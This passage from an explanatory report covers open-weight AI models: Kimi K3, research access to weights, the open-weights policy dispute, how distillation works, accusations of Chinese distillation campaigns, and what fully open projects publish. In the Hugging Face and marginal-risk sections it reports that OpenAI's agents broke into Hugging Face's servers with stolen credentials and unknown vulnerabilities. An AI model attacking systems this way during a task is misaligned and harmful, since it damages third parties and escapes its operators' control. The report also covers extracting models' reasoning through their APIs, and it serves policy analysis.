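Twenty H100s would cost $500,000 at the early-2025 price of $25,000 each. Moonshot's API charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If researcher A's 9,600 answers averaged 1,000 tokens and the prompts averaged 100, the bias test would cost about $147 through the API.

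Most people who want Kimi K3 will therefore probably use it through an API, and whoever runs that API can observe them, restrict them and cut them off. But no single host can deny A access to the model, as the developer of a closed model can. If one host turns A away, A can go to another or, with enough money, run the model without one.

### Research that needs the weights

Some research requires the weights, or at least deep access to a machine that holds them. This includes work on new fine-tuning methods and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its activations. It also includes work on compressing models by storing weights in fewer bits or removing some of them. Kapoor and colleagues add research that a closed model's safeguards would block. For example, one team used a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including toxic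 remarks.

Weights also keep results repeatable. Developers regularly retire closed models, and nobody can then check findings about them. A researcher who has the weights can rerun the same test on the same model ten years later.

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, measured how much scientists use open-weight models. They collected 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models released by 2024. They used a language model to classify 1.4 million citations, based on the surrounding text, as background mentions, uses of an unmodified model, or customisations such as fine-tuning. They corrected the counts for classification errors, which would otherwise have more than doubled the number of customisations.

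Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted have had open weights. This may partly reflect which models were available, rather than a preference for open weights. Of the 1,629 models, 48% had open weights, 8.6% had restricted access, 26% were never released, and the status of the rest was unclear. So about 85% of the models that outsiders could definitely use were open.

The figures on customisation are better evidence that the weights matter. Scientists customised the model in 40% of adoptions of open models and 18% of adoptions of closed ones. In the other 60% of open-model adoptions, they used the model as it was, and an API might have been enough in some of these cases. In others, scientists would still have had a reason to run the model themselves, such as patient records they could not send to another company.

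Use of closed models is catching up with use of open models. From 2020 to 2023 it grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open models, although closed models started from a much lower level. Much of the growth came from language models with more than 100 billion parameters.

The 78% also has little bearing on a model like Kimi K3. Vision models account for 62% of the use that Trišović and colleagues found, and nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The data end in 2024 and cover only models cited in papers, most of them in English.

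### Weights that stay on the developer's machines

Liang and colleagues suggest that a developer could host the weights for researchers, giving them more access than an API but less than a download. A researcher would log in to the developer's computers and could read activations, calculate gradients, switch off parts of the model or fine-tune a copy by a new method. The researcher could not download the weights or the fine-tuned copy, because the copy would reveal nearly as much as the original. The developer would also have to block measurements that reveal the weights.

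The developer keeps all four powers under this arrangement. It may learn more about the research than it would through an ordinary API, since it can log every experiment. This could deter a researcher with an unpublished method or confidential data. The advantage for the researcher is not having to buy twenty chips.

Hosting would suit work on interpretability and new fine-tuning methods well. It would help less with repeatability, because the developer could still retire the model unless it promised to keep the exact version available and paid to do so.

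The closest working example is Goodfire's embedded assessment at OpenAI, which covers the internals of OpenAI's models. Researcher A can't apply for the same access.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Kimi K3 also set off a political dispute. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

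On 24 July, three days before the weights came out, a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition, and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, and to avoid "premature restrictions" that would drive innovation abroad. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that rules penalising open models would let other countries lead in them.

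The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that closed models aren't safe by default either. Attackers can break into them, they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and if only a few companies control the best models, each company becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many more people look for flaws and give defenders models as capable as those attackers use.

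Dario Amodei replied a few days later in a statement on the website of Anthropic, which had not signed. He writes that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one a government trained in secret. His second worry is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here, because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. But he thinks banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

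Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes what he describes as the letter's claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. This overstates the letter, at least on safeguards. The signatories wrote only that open weights allow a broad community to develop safeguards, and that safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. His counterexample from biology is still good. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

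Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from open ones.

Neither side favours a ban, and they disagree mainly about when somebody has to show that a model is safe or dangerous. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. On open weights, Amodei has the better argument, because by the time a harm has been demonstrated, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The weak point in his plan is that it needs China's agreement, as he acknowledges. If American laboratories had to test their models and Moonshot did not, anyone could still download Moonshot's untested models.

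### Hugging Face's investigation

A real incident supports the signatories' claim about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used AI to reconstruct the attack, which involved more than 17,000 actions, according to SC Media. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried leading models through commercial APIs. It had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that none of the attacker's data or the credentials mentioned in it left the company.

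Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and it signed the letter, so it has an interest in giving this account. But OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face was already using open-source models to investigate when the two companies made contact.

Hugging Face might have met fewer refusals through an API if it had been one of the trusted partners that could use Claude Mythos 5. But the credentials would still have gone to another company's servers, and a victim can't wait for approval in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and running on their own infrastructure beforehand. The case shows that open weights can help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers, who can run GLM-5.2 just as easily.

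### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing an open-weight model by its marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with it beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. If a model gives instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, publishing its weights adds little danger.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk of open models. They judged this risk to be low in some cases where experience with earlier technology was a guide, such as the automated search for software vulnerabilities. That example is much less convincing after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and previously unknown vulnerabilities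 to run their own code on the company's servers. Those models were closed, but open ones are not far behind. Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved, and the thin evidence they found in 2024 does not show that the risk is low now.

Moonshot says that Kimi K3's overall performance trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it adds little ability beyond these closed models, but people who download its weights can use it unobserved. Its marginal risk therefore depends on how well the oversight of closed models works. If attackers can easily get round Fable 5's safeguards, Kimi K3 gives them little that they don't already have, but if the safeguards hold, it could give them a lot. The misuse of Claude that Anthropic reported fits either possibility, since the company caught the people involved, but only after they had started misusing the model.

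Kimi K3 is more capable than earlier open-weight models. It beat GLM-5.2 on every test where Moonshot reported scores for both. But comparing a new model with earlier open-weight models is a flawed guide to policy, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Each model in a long series could add only a little risk over the one before, and the total could still become large.

Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply measures any of this. Amodei's tests would help, but testing only what a model can do would not establish its marginal risk. Evaluators would also have to give the same tasks to people who had only existing tools, and test the versions users could make from the weights as well as the one the developer planned to publish.

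## Can someone with access to a model use it to build another?

An API is a direct asset, but anyone who saves enough of the text it returns could train another language model on that text, a process called distillation.

Developers routinely distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. Academics also often distil commercial models for research. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

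### How distillation works

Suppose researcher A has an API key and wants to build a small model that solves mathematics problems and shows its working. The model behind the API is the teacher, and A's model is the student.

A first chooses the prompts, which determine what the student can learn. If A collects 10,000 algebra problems and no geometry problems, the student will gain little of the teacher's ability in geometry.

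A then sends the problems and saves the answers, perhaps several for each problem. In mathematics, A can check the final result and throw out the wrong solutions. Checking the answer is much harder with, say, advice on a cover letter.

Finally, A trains the student on the pairs of problems and solutions. A would normally start from a model that somebody has already pre-trained, because 10,000 solutions are far too few to teach a model language from nothing. The student predicts the teacher's solution one token at a time, and its loss is:

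loss = −Σ log q(token)

Here q(token) is the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher wrote, and the sum runs over the whole solution. The loss is small when the student would probably have written the same thing. A could also have the teacher mark the student's own attempts and use the marks as rewards.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, describes a 2024 case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 model to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They selected about 5,000 answers and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages.

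The provider can monitor A's API use and close the account, but it can't take back the answers A has saved, so providers also rely on contracts. According to the same Reuters report, distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models.

### What the weights add

An answer shows only the token that the teacher picked at each step. Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" a 90% chance of coming next and "Sydney" 6%. Someone who sees only the answer learns that the teacher wrote "Canberra", while someone with the weights can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. The student can then learn to match all of them:

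loss = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where p is the teacher's probability for each possible token v, q is the student's, and the training program adds up the result over every position in the text. Some APIs return probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens, which gives part of this information.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) compares two ways to improve a small model that had already been fine-tuned on a larger model's answers. The small model had 8 billion parameters and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest for strong school students. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of chip time. Training it instead to match the larger model's probabilities, on text the small model had written itself, raised the score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800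 hours. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the probabilities, since the small model had also switched to learning from its own text. But the second method requires running the larger model on text the trainer chooses and reading its probabilities, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

A developer could also copy an open-weight model and train it further. The new model would start with everything the old one learned, including things the developer would never have thought to ask about. It would also inherit the old model's architecture, and its biases unless the developer finds and corrects them.

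Many projects combine one model's answers with another model's weights. In March 2023 a Stanford team built Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. The examples cost less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. Alpaca seemed to behave much like the OpenAI model, and similar projects soon followed, which raised the possibility that anyone could copy a leading model for a few hundred dollars.

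### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this possibility in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data was conversations that users had posted online, so it covered many subjects.

Paid raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On standard tests, though, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between the original LLaMA models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. Training on more data of the same kind hardly helped, but starting from a larger base model did. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and neat structure, but their facts were often wrong, and the raters evidently didn't check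 closely enough to notice.

In a second experiment in the paper, the researchers had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. LLaMA 13B scored 20 on this test before any imitation training, 15 after training on the broad conversations, and 27 after training on the targeted examples, close to ChatGPT's 31. So even in 2023, distillation could work when the builder wanted one narrow skill and chose the prompts for it.

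### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported a much more successful distillation in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the paper on its reasoning model R1. It assembled about 800,000 samples, mostly with R1's help. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with long worked solutions, which DeepSeek had filtered to remove wrong ones. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on these samples, without reinforcement learning.

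To find out whether a small model could have learned as much by itself, DeepSeek took a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and trained it by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. It then compared this model with the distilled one of the same size. The scores are percentages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
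|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

On AIME 2024, the distilled model solved nearly eight more of the 30 problems on average. The comparison favors distillation in one respect, because it leaves out the cost of training the teacher, R1. The distilled model also scored below R1 on all four tests. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

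### Why the two results differ

The main reason is probably that the students had to learn different things. Gudibande and colleagues tried to transfer ChatGPT's general ability, which depends on a vast number of facts, and no set of conversations covers more than a small part of them. DeepSeek mostly transferred the habit of trying an approach, checking it, and going back if it fails. That habit applies to thousands of problems, and R1's solutions showed it in full. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 usually gave a conclusion with little of the reasoning.

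DeepSeek's student models were also much better prepared. A Qwen model from late 2024 was pre-trained on far more mathematics and code than LLaMA, so it already had most of the knowledge the solutions required. DeepSeek could also filter out wrong solutions, because a program can check the answers to mathematics problems.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues found evidence that much of a fine-tuned model's ability comes from its base model. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 problems with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. It raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%, and making the model reason for longer before answering raised the score to 56.7%. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics that was new to the model, so they must mostly have trained it to use knowledge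 it already had.

But distillation may do more than bring out existing ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the base models they tested could solve more problems than the versions trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning had mainly made good solutions more frequent. A model distilled from R1, however, solved problems that its base model could not, apparently because it had learned some new methods from R1.

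### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

These experiments used hundreds of thousands of samples at most. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers from Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and of its ban on commercial access from China:

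- **MiniMax:** over 13 million exchanges, aimed at programming and the use of software tools.
- **Moonshot:** over 3.4 million, aimed at tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images. Anthropic says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- **DeepSeek:** over 150,000, aimed at reasoning. Some had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning.

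Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic holds the logs. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

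It isn't clear how much the three gained. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges are more than four times the number of samples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, but an exchange isn't necessarily a usable training example. A single programming task can take dozens of exchanges, and a careful developer discards many of the results. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

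The counts can change a lot. In a letter to two senators, covered by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic put the figure for May to July at over 151 million. Alibaba may have greatly increased its activity in July, or Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier activity to Alibaba.

### Did Moonshot distil Claude Fable 5?

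Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, *White House* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had accused the company of distilling Fable 5 to build K3. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training, although the US bars their sale to Chinese firms. In April, he had sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation, mostly from China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

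Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to another Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times. This doesn't rule out that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, since a model can have both a new architecture and distilled training data.

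Apart from three days in June, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public only from 1 July, 15 days before K3's launch. That is too late for Fable 5 to have had much influence, if any, on K3's pre-training. Influence on post-training doesn't seem impossible, though the schedule would have been tight. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in 14 days of July, so 15 days is long enough to collect a large set of answers, but Moonshot would also have had to filter them, train on them and test the result in the same period.

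Anthropic published more on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. It also claimed that Moonshot had obtained records of Claude's reasoning. Over ten days, Anthropic said, Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Most of these requests went to Opus, not Fable. If Moonshot kept the answers, it also had realistic prompts, since paying customers had written them.

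This evidence supports the general accusation much better than the one about Fable 5. Anthropic says that only one case in its September report, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos models. According to Infobae, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) tried to distill Fable, then gave up and turned to Opus. If Anthropic is referring to that attempt, the report contains no example of Moonshot distilling Fable 5. However, Anthropic selected notable cases for the report, so it may know of others.

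Two further claims concern Moonshot but not Fable 5. OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). An unnamed source told Reuters that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers became harder to collect. Unlike the American companies, this source is said to know Moonshot's operations.

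Moonshot probably trained on some of Claude's answers, but it is still unclear whether they made much difference to K3. The direct test would be to repeat K3's post-training without those answers and compare the two models. Only Moonshot could do this, and it has little reason to publish the result.

### What the US government has done

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, responded on 23 July by threatening sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. The same month, US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The Commerce Department also began an investigation, but Singh writes in *Why Moonshot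 AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that it concerns restricted chips.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of US AI models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

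The most forceful measure so far targets compute. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with advanced computing power above a threshold roughly equal to 750 H100 chips. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule applies whether or not the customer has distilled anything. As of early December, there were no reports that the threatened sanctions over distillation had been imposed.

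Just Security argues for sanctions because technical defences alone won't deter companies that face no penalty for being caught. The technology editor of Semafor disagrees, arguing that software can't be stopped at a border and that American companies should strengthen their own defences. Later reporting partly supports the editor. According to the unnamed sources in The Business Times, safeguards against distillation have slowed Moonshot and helped to delay Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5. Z.ai has continued to release strong models despite being on the Entity List since January 2025.

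### What API access can and can't supply

An API can supply a large amount of post-training data, including worked solutions, examples of tool use, and grades for another model's attempts. The data is most useful when the builder can check the answers and already has a capable base model.

An existing model's output would be a poor source of pre-training data. If each of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot contained 2,000 tokens of output, the total would be about 46 billion tokens. Moonshot pre-trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion, over 300 times as many. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) cites figures from *Fortune* that put the price of Fable 5's output at $50 per million tokens. At that price, 46 billion tokens would cost $2.3 million, which is little for a company of Moonshot's size, but 15.5 trillion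 would cost $775 million before any training.

A model's answers also reveal very little about its architecture. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported a small exception in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They spent under $20 to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, and with it the width of their internal layers, from the probabilities that the API then returned. OpenAI changed its API afterwards. A capable model can still help someone design a different architecture. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude for research on architectures and reinforcement learning as well as for distillation.

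A developer that trains on another model's answers still needs its own compute for pre-training, however many answers it collects. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would probably affect some Chinese developers sooner, because they interfere with the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing would have a major impact on the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Similarly, a source told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

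A builder who can't afford pre-training can start from released weights, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama, and pay only for further training. Most researchers can't afford even further training for a model as large as Kimi K3.

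## What do code, training data and compute add to a paper?

Researcher B from the first section has only a detailed paper and wants to build a model like the one it describes without starting from anyone else's weights. Liang and colleagues thought that in practice B would also need the code, the data and the compute.

A project that has published nearly everything makes it easier to see what a paper leaves out. K2-Horizon is a family of six language models from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The largest has 375 billion parameters. IFM has published the code, the training logs and a technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is more than 130 pages long.

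### Three kinds of code

Some of the code prepares the data. A paper might say that the developer respected the wishes of website owners who don't want their pages collected, which owners usually state in a file called robots.txt. Developers can do this in very different ways. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Apertus 1.5, describes two options for MINT-1T, a web collection of images and text. Keeping only the domains whose robots.txt files were on record would have removed roughly 96% of the collection. The developers instead removed only the domains known to have opted out, which was roughly 2%. The same sentence in a paper would fit both datasets, so B would have to look in the code to find out which one the developer used.

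Code sometimes doesn't do what its developers intended. The Apertus team discarded its first training run for the 8-billion-parameter model, partly because the launch scripts had silently missed the high-quality English web text, mathematics and code in the training data. A paper based on the team's plans would have described a data mixture that this run didn't use. Another script, meant to remove test questions from the training data, deleted a whole dataset because of one flagged sample, but the team caught this before training.

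The training code applies an update rule to every weight at every step. The K2 team used AdamW, a refinement of the simple rule in the first section. For each weight it keeps two running averages, m of the gradient g and v of the gradient's square. Leaving out two small corrections, the rule is:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.95 × old v + 0.05 × g²

new weight = old weight − η × (m / √v + λ × old weight)

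Here η is the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls each weight slightly towards zero. B can take the constants from the paper, but can't tell from the equations what to do with m and v when a run stops and restarts, or whether λ applies to every weight. When the K2 team changed the data mixture partway through its largest run, it discarded m and v and raised η from almost zero over the next 1,000 steps. The Apertus team applied weight decay to all trainable parameters because this helped keep some of the model's internal values from growing too large. Both teams reported their choices. A shorter paper might leave them out, but a working program has to include a choice for each.

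Some decisions are in neither the equations nor the code. The loss of the largest K2 model sometimes jumped, so a monitoring program checked it every 30 minutes and restarted training from a saved checkpoint if the loss stayed too high for ten steps in a row. Near step 199,555, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed there again. Only going back to step 196,000 fixed the problem. Soon afterwards, the run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 worked. The team deliberately leaves such cases to an engineer, who decides how far to go back. B could copy the monitor but would need different thresholds for another run, because these were suited to this run's losses.

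The third kind of code spreads the work over many chips, because a large model doesn't fit on one. For each parameter, training has to store at least the weight, its gradient, m and v. At four bytes each, these values take up 6.1 terabytes for the largest K2 model, which has 379 billion parameters. One of the Nvidia H200 chips that IFM used holds 141 gigabytes, so storing these values alone would take 44 chips.

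The K2 team's program divides the model in two ways. Within a server of eight chips, it cuts each layer's weights into slices. If a layer calculates y = Wx, each chip does the multiplication for its slice of W, and the chips exchange the results over a fast connection. Across servers, each chip stores only a share of the weights, collects the rest of a layer's weights just before they are needed, and then discards them. The servers work on different examples, and the program combines their gradients.

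In principle, the result is the same as on one enormous chip, so none of this appears in the equations that define the model, but it does affect how fast training runs. Another method gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. The K2 team avoided it because some chips sit idle waiting for others. The Apertus team used it and found that one variant halved the training speed of its 70-billion-parameter model on long texts.

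B may not need the original developer's version of this third kind of code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, publishes the training software for its Olmo models as *OLMo-core*, and in October 2026 it released a redesigned version for large mixture-of-experts models. B could adapt it to a model that someone else has described. OLMo-core relies on outside packages for some functions, so B would have to find versions that work together. General training software can't replace the data-processing code, which reflects one team's choices about one dataset.

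### Four ways to disclose training data

The least a developer can publish about its data is a description. IFM describes its pre-training data as web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. B learns roughly what the model has read from this, but could satisfy it with thousands of different datasets. (Legal duties to describe training data generally stop well short of requiring the files.)

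A list of sources is more useful, especially with proportions. In the first two stages of training for Apertus 1.5, 47.5% of the text came from dclm-edu, a collection of English web pages, and 20.1% came from FineWeb2-HQ-Plus, a multilingual collection. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD chips, also covers the data mixtures. B can download any sources that are public, but can't do much with an entry like "licensed books".

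With a processing recipe, B can also turn raw sources into training data. For FineWeb2-HQ-Plus, the recipe includes a classifier that scores documents for quality, and the dataset contains the top-scoring 10% in each language. IFM has published the programs for its later training stages but expects others to regenerate the data for those stages. If a language model writes some of the text in a recipe, the recipe will produce different text each time.

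Only the files give B exactly the data the model was trained on, because a recipe can stop producing the same dataset even if nobody changes it. The Apertus team applies opt-outs retroactively. If a website's owner opts out this year, the team also removes copies of its pages from earlier years, so anyone who follows the recipe next year will get a slightly smaller dataset. That is fair to the owner, but a researcher who wants to repeat the original training needs the removed pages.

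### Why developers rarely publish the files

Liang and colleagues noted in 2022 that access to training data was rare. Copyright is an obvious reason. A developer that publishes its training data distributes copies of every article and book in it, which may require permission even in a country where training on them doesn't. Web text also contains personal details, and large web collections can include abusive or illegal material. A company that keeps its data secret avoids distributing any of this and reveals less to its competitors.

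The Apertus team could be open about its training data because it had been strict in selecting it. It excluded even public datasets if they were licensed only for research or noncommercial use. It removed personal information and toxic content from the text. It also left a random subset of tokens out of the loss, so that the model would never learn to predict every word of a passage and would be less likely to repeat it verbatim. These rules exclude useful material, and a developer can't apply them after training on copyrighted books.

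Ai2's FlexOlmo lets data owners contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each owner trains a separate module on private data and contributes only the module. Ai2 reports that the Danish Foundation Models project is using FlexOlmo to combine expertise without pooling sensitive data. Outsiders still can't inspect the modules' training data.

### Which studies need the data

The files matter most to researchers who want to know where a model's behaviour came from. The Apertus team noticed that its pre-trained model sometimes reproduced odd instructions or described unrelated images with the same stock phrases. The cause was a public dataset of image captions, some of which still contained parts of the prompt given to the model that wrote them. Someone with only the weights could have seen this behaviour but would have had to guess at its cause.

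*A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) lists other uses of fully open models, including studies of how a model acquires and forgets knowledge during training. Those studies also need checkpoints. For example, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2 model lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at one checkpoint and had recovered by the next, with no matching jump in the loss. Ai2 says outside researchers have used its published material to trace the origins of a model's reasoning and to find reused human writing.

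If the developer also publishes the order of a model's training data, researchers can make cleaner comparisons. IFM trained its 3.7B and 36B models on identical batches at every step, and did the same with its 7B and 32B models. A difference between the two models in a pair therefore can't be due to the training data or its order.

### What the fully open projects publish

A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, training data and a description of the method. If a developer builds on somebody else's model, publishing only its own additions doesn't make the result fully open. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on an open search system, applies this test to DR Tulu, a research assistant from Ai2. Ai2 released the weights, data and code from DR Tulu's own training, but DR Tulu isn't fully open because it started from an open-weight model whose pre-training data isn't fully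 available.

The table lists what three recent projects published. Olmicro is the latest release in the Olmo line, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes it as a set of small models for research on modest hardware.

| | Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | Olmicro (November 2026) | K2-Horizon (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Two models, 8B and 70B | Five base models, 275M to 2.7B | Six models, 0.9B to 375B |
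| Earlier weights | Major checkpoints and the result of each post-training stage | 1,707 checkpoints | 380 checkpoints |
| Code | 14 main repositories, covering data, training and evaluation | Training code | 17 repositories, from data preparation to inference |
| Data | A list of all datasets, with versions and licences; seven datasets of the team's own | Training data | 21.6 terabytes for pre-training; programs to regenerate the rest |
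| Other | The charter of principles behind the model's behaviour | Logs, evaluation results and short architecture experiments | Logs of 58 training runs |

The Apertus team leaves most of its training data with the many publishers that originally released it. Anyone can download the datasets, but any publisher could withdraw its own. The team trained Apertus 1.5 on MegaMath, a mathematics collection from IFM, one of these publishers.

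Such claims are worth checking on the day. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reported on 3 September that the K2-Horizon release included the training data. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, tried to open the two linked datasets the next day and got an access error. The page for the largest model stated that its data, training code and earlier checkpoints would come later. By November, IFM's report listed all of them with links.

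Even these projects depend partly on closed processes. The Apertus team used four open-weight models, including Kimi-K2.6, to write some of the worked reasoning in its fine-tuning data. B can download that reasoning but can't trace it back to Kimi-K2.6's training data. This is distillation, and the objection that disqualifies DR Tulu applies in a weaker form because Apertus uses some text from other models but none of their weights.

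### How good are fully open models?

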